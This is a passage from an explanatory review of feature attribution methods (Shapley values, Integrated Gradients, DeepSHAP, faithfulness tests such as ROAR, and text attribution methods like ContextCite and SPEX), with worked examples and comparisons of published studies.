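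Schut and colleagues raise a related doubt about the uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley. The proof relies on a theorem from economics, which assumes smooth functions that never decrease, and they leave open whether the result extends to ordinary neural networks. Without a proof for those networks, the claim that no other method satisfies the same axioms is weaker, though Baseline Shapley still satisfies them.

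### How far apart the scores are in practice

Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases from each of two known formulas, one with five inputs and one with eight, and fitted neural networks to the simulated data. The first formula had no interactions, so the two methods would have agreed exactly on the formula itself, but they differed slightly on the fitted network. The second formula included a maximum, an absolute value and a squared term, and the differences were larger, though the researchers judged them "not excessively big".

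The gap can be much wider on images. Schut and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, and treated each pixel as an element. They estimated Baseline Shapley values for 40 pictures, using 10,000 random orders for each, and measured each method's squared error relative to the size of those values. Integrated Gradients had an error above 1.1, which is worse than the error of 1 that a map of all zeros would have.

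Their own method, MMBS, lies between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. It puts the elements in a random order, divides them into groups, and moves one group at a time along a straight line to its explicand values. It is the same as Integrated Gradients when there is a single group, and the same as Baseline Shapley when each group has one element. Eight groups were enough to bring the error very close to zero after 10,000 orders. Most of the difference between the methods on this network evidently comes from moving a few large blocks of pixels one after another instead of moving all the pixels together.

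MMBS is also much faster. On ResNet-50, which takes 150,528 color values as input, a single random order took 696 seconds when elements were changed one at a time and 0.23 seconds when they were changed in eight groups. At these speeds, 1,024 orders would take more than eight days one element at a time and about four minutes in groups. However, Schut and colleagues could not compute a reliable Baseline Shapley reference for networks of this size, so the evidence that eight groups are enough comes mainly from the small network.

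### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients scores over baselines drawn from a dataset, just as the interventional Shapley value averages Baseline Shapley values. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and estimates the average by sampling. Each sample draws one baseline and one random point on the line between it and the explicand, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the explicand and the baseline. Using many baselines therefore takes no more passes than using one, for the same number of samples.

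For the dataset in which half the rows are (1, 0, 0) and half are (1, 1, 1), the expected gradients for F are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. These match the interventional Shapley values because F is multilinear. Individual gradient samples vary widely. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), b's score is 1.2 a fifth of the way along the line and 5.4 nine-tenths of the way along. With the baseline (1, 1, 1), it is 0. Expected gradients scores add up correctly only on average, while the scores from each sampled order in the Shapley calculation add up correctly for that order's baseline.

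Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for use during training, where they penalized networks for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighboring pixels. With Integrated Gradients, this can take hundreds of extra gradient calculations per training step. With expected gradients, one was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more samples, and they used 100 for each map they published.

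### Why DeepSHAP depends on how the model is coded

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT, which passes scores backward through a network, by applying the Shapley value one layer at a time. Starting at the output, it divides each operation's change from the baseline among its direct inputs, then divides each of those shares among the inputs one layer further back. Most operations are simple enough for this to be quick, so DeepSHAP needs only about one forward and backward pass per baseline. It then averages the scores over the baselines.

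The attributions can depend on the order of the operations. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model x1·x2·x3, with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of ones. If the code multiplies x1 by x2 and then multiplies the result by x3, the last multiplication gives half the credit to x3 and half to x1·x2. The second half is split equally between x1 and x2, so each gets a quarter.

| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
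|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, (x1·x2)·x3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| DeepSHAP, x1·(x2·x3) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All four sets of scores are complete, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. Testing F and G would not reveal it either, because they contain only products of two elements, and DeepSHAP gives 2, 3 and 3 for both.

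DeepLIFT has the same weakness in the ReLU units that many networks use. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two ways to code one function:

ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The two versions always give equal outputs. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the first version, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, with x1 contributing 3 and x2 contributing −1. The outer ReLU turns this rise of 2 into a rise of 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions to 1.5 and −0.5. In the second version, the contributions are 2 and −1, and the outer ReLU leaves them unchanged. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions.

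In the product example, x1 and x3 have identical roles and values, but DeepSHAP gives one of them twice the score of the other. This happens within a single network, so it can matter even to an analyst who has only one network to explain and may not care that an equivalent network would get different scores.

### What each method costs for 196 image patches

Suppose we want to score the 196 patches of an image:

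| Method | Passes through the model | Type of pass | Do more patches need more passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 1 | Forward and backward | No |
| DeepSHAP | about 1 per baseline | Forward and backward | No |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | Forward and backward | No |
| Single removal | 197 | Forward only | Yes |
| Shapley value, 100 calls per patch | about 19,600 | Forward only | Yes |

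Schut and colleagues' timings imply that a forward and backward pass took roughly three to six times as long as a model call. At that ratio, fifty steps of Integrated Gradients take as long as 150 to 300 model calls, so single removal takes about as long as Integrated Gradients for this image. The Shapley estimate takes about 65 to 130 times as long as Integrated Gradients.

Which method is faster depends on the number of input elements. For the ten columns of the diabetes data, single removal needs 11 calls and is faster than Integrated Gradients. For the 150,528 color values of a ResNet-50 input, it needs 150,529 calls, while Integrated Gradients still needs 50 passes.

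Fifty steps may not be enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the scores within 5% of the exact integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend adding up the scores and using more steps if the total is too far from the change in output. For F, their formula with 50 steps gives 2, 3.06 and 3.06, which add up to 8.12 instead of 8.

Integrated Gradients scores every pixel, and the scores in a patch add up to the score the patch would get if we treated it as one element, because the pixels follow the same straight line from the baseline to the input either way. Shapley values do not add up like this. If three pixels raise the output by 6 only when all are present, each scores 2. If we merge two of them into a patch, the patch scores 3, although the two separate scores add up to 4. The analyst therefore has to choose the patches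 before calculating Shapley values, and dividing the image differently requires new model calls.

### Memory, access and models without slopes

A backward pass reuses the results of every layer, so the software has to store them during the forward pass. An ordinary model call can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Gradient methods therefore need more memory per input, and fewer inputs fit on a graphics processor at once.

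Except for adaptive estimators such as ShapleyOG, all of these methods can run in batches, because the analyst can list the altered inputs in advance. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, a library of attribution methods, lists the memory for Integrated Gradients as growing with the number of steps. Processing the steps in smaller batches uses less memory and gives the same scores.

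Limited access to a model can rule out gradient methods, regardless of how much computation they take. They need the model's weights, or at least a service that returns gradients. If a company offers only its model's predictions, an outside auditor has to use removal. DeepLIFT also needs software with a rule for each type of nonlinear operation in the network. Captum provides rules for only a small set, so someone has to add any others.

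Gradient methods also fail on decision trees, whose output stays constant until an element crosses a threshold and then jumps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. For the tree that calculates 6(b + c − bc), Integrated Gradients would give b and c scores of zero, although together they raise the output by 6. Feng and colleagues recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data partly because tree models are common there. They also note that an earlier attempt to extend Integrated Gradients to models with jumps used Baseline Shapley at each jump.

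### The artificial inputs behind the scores

Removal and gradient methods both depend on the model's output for artificial inputs. With a black baseline, removal methods black out some patches of a photograph, while Integrated Gradients darkens the whole photograph. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the darkened photographs more realistic. Darkening also avoids creating a grid of black squares, which a network could mistake for a crossword puzzle, distorting the removal scores.

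The advantage is smaller for other inputs. In a table that codes sex as 0 or 1, a line between two patients of different sexes passes through values such as 0.5, which no patient has. When expected gradients uses training photographs as baselines, the points along the line are blends of two photographs.

Removal methods and Integrated Gradients evaluate a model on different inputs, so each can miss differences between models that the other detects. The models 2a + 6bc and 2a + 6bc² have the same output for all eight coalitions of a, b and c, so every removal method gives them identical scores. Integrated Gradients gives 2, 3 and 3 for the first and 2, 2 and 4 for the second. Two networks could instead behave alike on darkened photographs but differently on photographs with missing patches. Their Integrated Gradients scores would then be the same, but their Shapley values could be completely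 different.

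## Which attributions match the model's behavior best in experiments?

Researchers compare attribution methods by using each method's scores to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, then making the change and checking the prediction. They call a close match between prediction and behavior faithfulness.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test ranks the elements by score, replaces them with baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest, and records the output after each replacement. If the top elements support the prediction, the output falls early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the elements in the same order. The output should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

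For G, single removal ranks a first, while the Shapley value ranks b and c first. The deletion test gives these outputs:

| Method | Order of removal | None removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | a, b, c | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley value | b, c, a | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |

Single removal is ahead after one step and the Shapley value after two. The Shapley value wins on average.

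A good result shows that the top-ranked elements have a large effect when the analyst removes them in that order and replaces them with that substitute. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't check their size. For G, scores of 2, 300 and 300 would do as well as 2, 3 and 3.

For some models, no ranking is best at every step. In F, the best single element to restore is a, which gives an output of 2, but the best pair is b and c, which leaves out a and gives 6. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the ranking with the best area also gives the best set of every size, provided each best set contains the smaller best sets. Møller et al. acknowledge that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

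### Sensitivity-n

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group of n elements, the scores add up to the fall in output when the whole group is removed. Single removal satisfies it for n = 1 by definition, and complete methods satisfy it when n is the total number of elements. The paper proves that none of the methods it compares can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

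Researchers therefore measure how closely the two quantities correlate. For G, they are:

| Elements removed | Fall in output | Sum of single-removal scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| b and c | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Single removal has a correlation of 1 when elements are removed one at a time and −1 when they are removed in pairs. The Shapley value has the opposite correlations, −1 for single elements and 1 for pairs. A high correlation means the scores predict which groups of that size matter more, but the scores can still be too large or too small. In F, for example, Shapley values of 2, 3 and 3 correlate perfectly with single-removal effects of 2, 6 and 6.

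Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion, which replaced one element at a time with zero, with four methods that pass scores backward through the network: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. They used two kinds of network for handwritten digits, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the larger Inception V3 for ImageNet, and two networks that classify film reviews. For each input, they removed 100 random groups of n elements at each n tested, from one to about 80% of the elements. They then averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset.

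Occlusion was better at identifying the few most important elements, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as n grew. The researchers recommend Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many elements together. On one of the film review networks, all the methods performed almost perfectly at nearly every n, because each word's effect hardly depended on the others.

The same reversal occurred in a deletion test on a picture of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit, and occlusion did not. For roughly the first 20 pixels, removing those that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster. After that, Integrated Gradients was ahead. The researchers suggest that each pixel in the empty space had little effect alone, but removing several together lowered the output, as with b and c in G.

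### When the test and the method remove inputs the same way

Single removal gets a perfect score for n = 1 because the test repeats the calculation that produced the scores. Some published tests have this flaw. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) correlates the score of each section of an electrical signal with the drop in probability from occluding only that section. Single removal with the same sections and baseline would always get a correlation of 1.

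A deletion test is circular in a weaker sense. If it uses the same baseline as single removal, no method can do better than single removal at the first step, though others can do better at later steps. The Shapley value has a similar advantage in the infidelity test, which measures the average squared error from using the scores to predict the effects of random changes to the input. If the test removes elements with KernelSHAP's probabilities, no other complete scores can have a lower error, because Shapley values are the solution to KernelSHAP's regression, which minimizes the same error.

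The choice of which elements to change in a test can also favor a method. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which scores shapes within an image, inserts and deletes whole shapes to test its own explanations, but pixels or regions to test other methods. The power quality study instead removes one fixed-size section at a time for every method, so that no method benefits from its own resolution.

Circularity is harmless if the analyst wants to know what happens when someone blacks out part of a photograph, but not if they treat a good result as evidence that the method explains the model better in general.

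The ranking that scores best depends on how the test changes the inputs. Suppose the model is 3x1 + x2 and the explicand is (1, 10). Replacing x1 with zero changes the output by 3, and replacing x2 with zero changes it by 10, so a good ranking puts x2 first. If the test adds the same random amount to either input, the output changes three times as much for x1, so x1 should come first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for linear models in general. Replacing inputs with zeros favors occlusion, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep an element. Adding noise favors methods that use the gradient without multiplying by the input.

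They then ran deletion tests on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a range of substitutes for the deleted pixels, including noise, single colors, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the substitute, so a researcher could favor a particular method by choosing the substitute.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues distrust them because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of substitute values, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to ordinary photographs. A stable insertion ranking may therefore mostly reflect how quickly each method makes the image resemble the training data.

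The proposed substitute is an image optimized separately for each network so that the last layer receives only zeros. It removed information more effectively than the usual substitutes and stayed closer to the training data. But the evaluation is still circular, because an attribution method that used the same image as its baseline would have an advantage.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of a network's failure on altered images comes from their being unlike the images it was trained on. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore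 still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

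If accuracy falls sharply, the method found pixels whose information a network could not recover from the rest of the image. The researchers used ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes), and repeated the training five times for each setting. They also included two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and a filter that marks edges.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. Averaging each method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image did not help. But averaging the squares of those scores (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad) did far better than random on all three datasets. The study did not test occlusion or Shapley values.

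Negative scores probably explain part of the poor result. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic scores without averaging, the rankings became slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some scores are negative. Pixels that count strongly against the predicted class come last in the original ranking, although a new network could learn a lot from them.

Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images, but the scores describe the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose b and c are equal in every row of a dataset, and the test removes b. A retrained model can use c instead and lose no accuracy, while F with b removed would lose 6 points. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method identifies the dataset's key features. In its own ROAR test, occlusion with baseline images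 from a generative network did best of all.

A new network can also learn from the shape of the missing region. If a method removes exactly a bird's pixels, it leaves a bird-shaped patch of average color. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* notes that ordinary insertion and deletion tests can also leak information through the mask's shape, and adds a test called ROAD that tries to account for this.

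ROAR also seems to give smoother maps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Methods with smoother maps found important pixels sooner. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, the method caught up with the two best ones. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so the improvement probably came from the test itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD.

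### Planted features with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating data where they know which elements matter. A high score then shows that a method finds the elements they planted.

Hooker and colleagues used this approach to check ROAR. They generated data with 16 elements, only four of which contained the signal that determined the label. All 16 also contained a shared noise signal and a little noise of their own. They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative elements first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model, it did not fall until all 12 were removed.

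The researchers conclude that the test without retraining was wrong, but the rapid fall in accuracy may have correctly shown what the original model relied on. Their formula sets which elements carry information about the signal, not which elements the model uses. For example, suppose there is a signal z, a noise value η and two elements, x1 = z/10 + η and x2 = η. The model 10(x1 − x2) recovers z exactly. The element x2 reveals nothing about z by itself, but the model needs it to cancel the noise, and setting it to zero changes the output to z + 10η. A linear model fitted to the 16 elements would generally use the uninformative ones in the same way.

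Building a model with a known formula, such as F or G, solves this problem. We know that G uses b and c, so single removal, which scores both zero, would fail a test of which elements the model uses. Both single removal and the Shapley value would pass the same test on F, since neither gives any element a zero. But we can't determine from the formula alone how to divide the 6 points between b and c. A method that passes on a short formula may also fail on a large network, where nobody knows the right answer.

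### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored the words and word fragments in prompts to six small language models (137 million to 1.7 billion parameters). They compared occlusion, input times gradient, gradient SHAP, LIME and ReAgent, which replaces parts of the prompt with plausible alternatives. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input, so it is closer to expected gradients than to sampling coalitions.

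They also tested their own single-removal method, which substitutes likely values for the removed word. It compares the log-probability of the model's response with and without knowledge of that word, averaging over every possible replacement, weighted by the probability the model assigns it.

The study used infidelity and three removal tests: a deletion curve, the drop in output after removing the top-ranked words, and the drop after keeping only those words. The new method was better than the others or close to them in most cases. The researchers draw no general conclusion about whether occlusion or the gradient methods did better.

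The study used only seven prompts. Four ask for the continuation of a short passage and three ask a question, including what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. If two methods were equally good and never tied, there would still be a 12.5% chance that either one would win on at least six of the seven prompts. The study compares six methods, or 15 pairs, so a few lopsided results would be unsurprising. Running the same prompts on six models tests whether a result depends on the model, but not whether it holds for other prompts. The comparison can reveal a method that fails badly, but it is too small to rank methods that perform similarly.

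Møller and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Their method, Ra-NEM, is a trained explainer that learns to maximize the area under these curves, so it takes circularity to the extreme. They measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area, with a blurred image as the substitute for insertion and zeros for deletion. They also tried three substitutes on one of the networks, ConvNeXt:

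| Method | Average, four networks | ConvNeXt, noise | ConvNeXt, zeros | ConvNeXt, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

Gradient SHAP averaged 0.343. RISE beat both gradient methods on average, but took about 140 times as long as Integrated Gradients. Results also varied by network. RISE came first on VGG16, where it beat Ra-NEM, which was trained on the test's own score, by 0.139, but it did poorly on ConvNeXt and on a vision transformer.

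The three methods rank in the same order for every substitute. This seems to contradict Picard and colleagues, but three methods with large gaps between them are less likely to change places than 15 that may be close together. The substitute still changed the size of the gaps. RISE led Integrated Gradients by 0.128 with noise and by only 0.038 with blur.

*DeepFaith* (2025) compared occlusion with Integrated Gradients using ten faithfulness tests. The results for two networks trained on the same set of OCT scans, a type of medical image, were:

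| Network | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Mean rank, ten tests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Occlusion | 0.845 | 0.360 | 6.5 |
| First | Integrated Gradients | 0.347 | 0.259 | 7.6 |
| Second | Occlusion | 0.930 | 0.316 | 8.4 |
| Second | Integrated Gradients | 0.692 | 0.250 | 4.8 |

On both networks, Occlusion scored best on the insertion test and Integrated Gradients scored best on the deletion test. Which method was better overall depended on the network, even though the type of image was the same.

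*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found the opposite pattern for networks that outline objects in photographs. A method that removes regions did best on deletion, and a gradient method did best on insertion. Another gradient method was the fastest and gave the most stable scores. Insertion tended to favor broader maps, and the researchers decided not to rank methods by insertion alone.

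### Where the results agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that the best method depends on how many elements are removed together. Single removal better predicts the effect of removing one or a few elements, while complete methods such as Integrated Gradients do better with larger groups. Ancona and colleagues found this on several types of network, as the methods' definitions suggest. The differences disappear when a model is nearly linear, as with one of the film review networks.

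The studies disagree most about Integrated Gradients. It did well for large groups of elements in the sensitivity-n tests and beat occlusion in *DeepFaith*'s deletion tests, but Hooker and colleagues found it no better than a random ranking. These results can all be correct, because the first two tests alter inputs to the original network, while Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR, measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. The reversal between insertion and deletion is harder to explain, because *DeepFaith* and the segmentation study used different networks, images and versions of the methods, any of which could have caused it.

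There is less evidence about Shapley values estimated by sampling coalitions, which neither Møller and colleagues nor Shilpika and colleagues included in their experiments. In the sentence-pruning study by Chen, Hou and colleagues, these estimates were about as accurate as single removal.

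## What changes when the input is text for a language model?

The sentence-pruning study by Chen, Hou and colleagues used a small network that could score any set of sentences directly. A large language model instead reads a text and writes an answer. To explain that answer by removal, an analyst must decide what counts as an element, how to remove one, and how to turn an answer into a number.

### Elements, removal and output

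Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An analyst can score each token or group tokens into words, sentences or retrieved passages. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) scored the sentences in the text supplied with a question. In their datasets, the average news article had 32 sentences, and the average Wikipedia article in one collection had 166. A sentence is sometimes too large a unit. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that one sentence may contain several facts, while a reader may want the source of a single number or name.

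Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove sentences by deleting them, which leaves ordinary prose but can change the meaning of the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces each removed word with a mask token, which keeps the gap visible. Models such as BERT learned to fill such gaps during training, but most chatbots did not, so for them a mask token is an unusual string that may have effects of its own. A third option is to replace the removed text with neutral text.

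To measure the output, the analyst can calculate the probability of the original answer given each partial text, usually as a logarithm. Each calculation takes one pass through the model, but the model's provider has to reveal the probabilities. Otherwise, the analyst can have the model write a new answer for each partial text and measure its similarity to the original, by converting both answers to vectors with an embedding model and comparing the vectors' directions.

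These choices can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but if we delete the second sentence, "He" refers to John.

Suppose we ask whether John visits San Francisco, and the model answers "No" with probability 0.8. Deleting the first sentence changes nothing. Deleting the second lowers the probability to 0.1, and the model now answers "Yes", which has a similarity of 0.6 to "No". Deleting the third raises the probability to 0.95. If we instead replace the second sentence with "Another person lives somewhere else", the probability stays at 0.8. Neutral text in place of the other two sentences has the same effect as deleting them. The single-removal scores are:

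| Sentence removed | Deletion, log-probability of "No" | Neutral text, log-probability of "No" | Deletion, similarity of new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John lives in Boston | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charlie lives in New York | 2.08 | 0 | 0.4 |
| He sometimes visits San Francisco | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |

The sentence about Charlie has the highest score under deletion and scores zero under substitution. Both scores are correct, because the answer depended on there being another person for "He" to refer to, but not on that person's name or city.

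The similarity scores don't show the effect of the last sentence. Removing it made "No" more likely, but the model was already answering "No", so the answer didn't change. Single removal can't produce a negative score with this output, because the original answer's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value.

### When the model's answers are random

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This randomness doesn't affect the probability of a fixed answer, but it does affect how similar a newly generated answer is to the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how this affects Shapley values.

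With two elements, the scores are:

score of a = ½ [ v(a) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(ab) − v(b) ]

score of b = ½ [ v(b) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(ab) − v(a) ]

When we add the two formulas, v(a) and v(b) cancel, leaving v(ab) − v(none). But v(a) cancels only if it has the same value in both formulas. Suppose v(none) is 0.2, v(b) is 0.5 and v(ab) is 1. We run the model twice with only a present and get 0.9 for the first formula and 0.7 for the second. Then a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.3, which add up to 0.9 instead of 0.8.

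Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by caching, or storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it. The scores are 0.6 and 0.2 if the stored value of v(a) is 0.9, but 0.5 and 0.3 if it is 0.7. Both pairs add up to 0.8, so completeness doesn't show how much the scores depend on chance. The researchers acknowledge that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. An analyst can average several answers for each coalition to reduce the noise, and cache the average to keep the scores complete.

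Caching doesn't guarantee a score of zero for an irrelevant element either. Naudot and colleagues say the dummy property holds, but only in the sense that an element scores zero if adding it never changes the observed output. Even if the model ignores a sentence, its answers with and without that sentence are sampled separately, so they can differ by chance and give the sentence a nonzero score.

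They compared four versions of the calculation:

| Version | Model calls for 10 elements | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | 10,240 | No |
| Shapley value, cached | 1,024 | Yes |
| Sliding window of three elements | 64 | No |
| Single removal | 11 | No |

The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values for a few neighboring elements while keeping all the others, then moves the window along by one element and repeats. Each element's final score is its average over the windows that contain it. For F, with windows of two, b scores 6 alongside a and 3 alongside c, so its average is 4.5. With 2 for a and 3 for c, the scores add up to 9.5 instead of 8. Although b and c have identical roles in F, their scores differ because b is in the middle. If two sentences repeat the same fact but are too far apart to share a window, this method has the same problem with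 redundancy as single removal.

In the experiment, gpt-4.1-mini received lists of 4 to 10 symptoms and named the most likely disease. Each symptom was an element, and the output was the similarity between the new answer and the original one. The researchers used the full Shapley calculation without caching as their reference for the exact scores. The cached version agreed with this reference most consistently, followed by the sliding window and then single removal. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both full Shapley calculations and roughly linearly for the sliding window and single removal.

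The cached version uses the same formula as the reference, so its close agreement is unsurprising. The reference is also random, so some of the disagreement is noise. The test used one model and short lists, so it is weak evidence about long documents.

### ContextCite

Caching still leaves 2^98 coalitions for a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite explained an answer based on such a text with 32 model calls. It works as follows:

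1. For each call, keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the original answer's probability given the remaining text, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear function to the results with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

Unlike ordinary regression, LASSO can work with fewer calls than coefficients if most sentences don't affect the answer. If k of d sentences affect it, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to k log d. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether only a few sentences matter by removing one sentence at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. Usually only a few of these removals changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

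The scores differ from Shapley values. An ordinary regression that weighted all coalitions equally would give each element its Banzhaf value, which is its average marginal contribution over all coalitions. For F and G, this gives the usual 2, 3 and 3. But if three elements add 6 only when all are present, each gets 1.5 instead of its Shapley value of 2, and the scores total 4.5 instead of 6. LASSO's penalty then shrinks the scores further.

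Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two language models. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they deleted the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat single removal, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Single removal needs about 167 calls for the Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences. The random-deletion test favors ContextCite somewhat, because ContextCite's training data comes from removing sentences in the same way. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few calls.

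Planted text can be used to test an attribution method because the correct answer is known. In one test, documents contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a model's response. The hidden instruction got the highest score in 90 of the 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B.

The analyst can use the same calls to explain any statement in the answer by calculating that statement's probability given the answer so far. However, including the earlier text can hide a source. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so the passage with his birth date may get almost no credit for the second sentence.

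The linear function can also fail when several sentences repeat the same fact, which creates the same redundancy as in G. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few random deletions out of the regression and checking whether the scores predict their effects. These predictions were less accurate when they scored words instead of sentences. They suggest this is because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and words depend more strongly on each other than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) nevertheless applies the same regression to individual tokens.

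### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang and colleagues use the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to show that a linear function can miss interactions between words. Suppose a classifier outputs 4 for the full sentence, −4 without "never", and 0 without "fails" or without both words. The best linear function gives "never" a score of 4 and "fails" a score of 0. Adding an interaction term makes the fit exact, with scores of 0 for "never", −4 for "fails", and 8 for the pair. These scores show that "fails" is negative by itself and that "never" reverses its effect.

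A hundred words form about 75 million groups of five, far too many to fit them all. SPEX searches for the few strong interactions without listing the rest. It writes the value function as a sum of the terms used by OddSHAP, each of which changes sign when the coalition gains or loses a member of its group. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each involves only a few elements. It then finds them in three steps:

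1. Run the model on a designed set of masks that sorts the terms into 256 bins. The outputs reveal the sum of the terms in each bin.
2. Repeat with shifted masks, which reverse the signs of some terms. If a bin contains only one large term, the pattern of sign changes identifies its group. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise.
3. Sort the terms into bins in three different ways, and use the terms already identified to separate those that still share a bin.

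Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with inputs of up to about 1,000 elements. They measured faithfulness as the fitted function's R² on 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each element a single score.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. In one 128-sentence text, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how well this comparison fits, because the human annotations only list sentences, while SPEX outputs combinations of them. A match shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that the model combined them as a person would.

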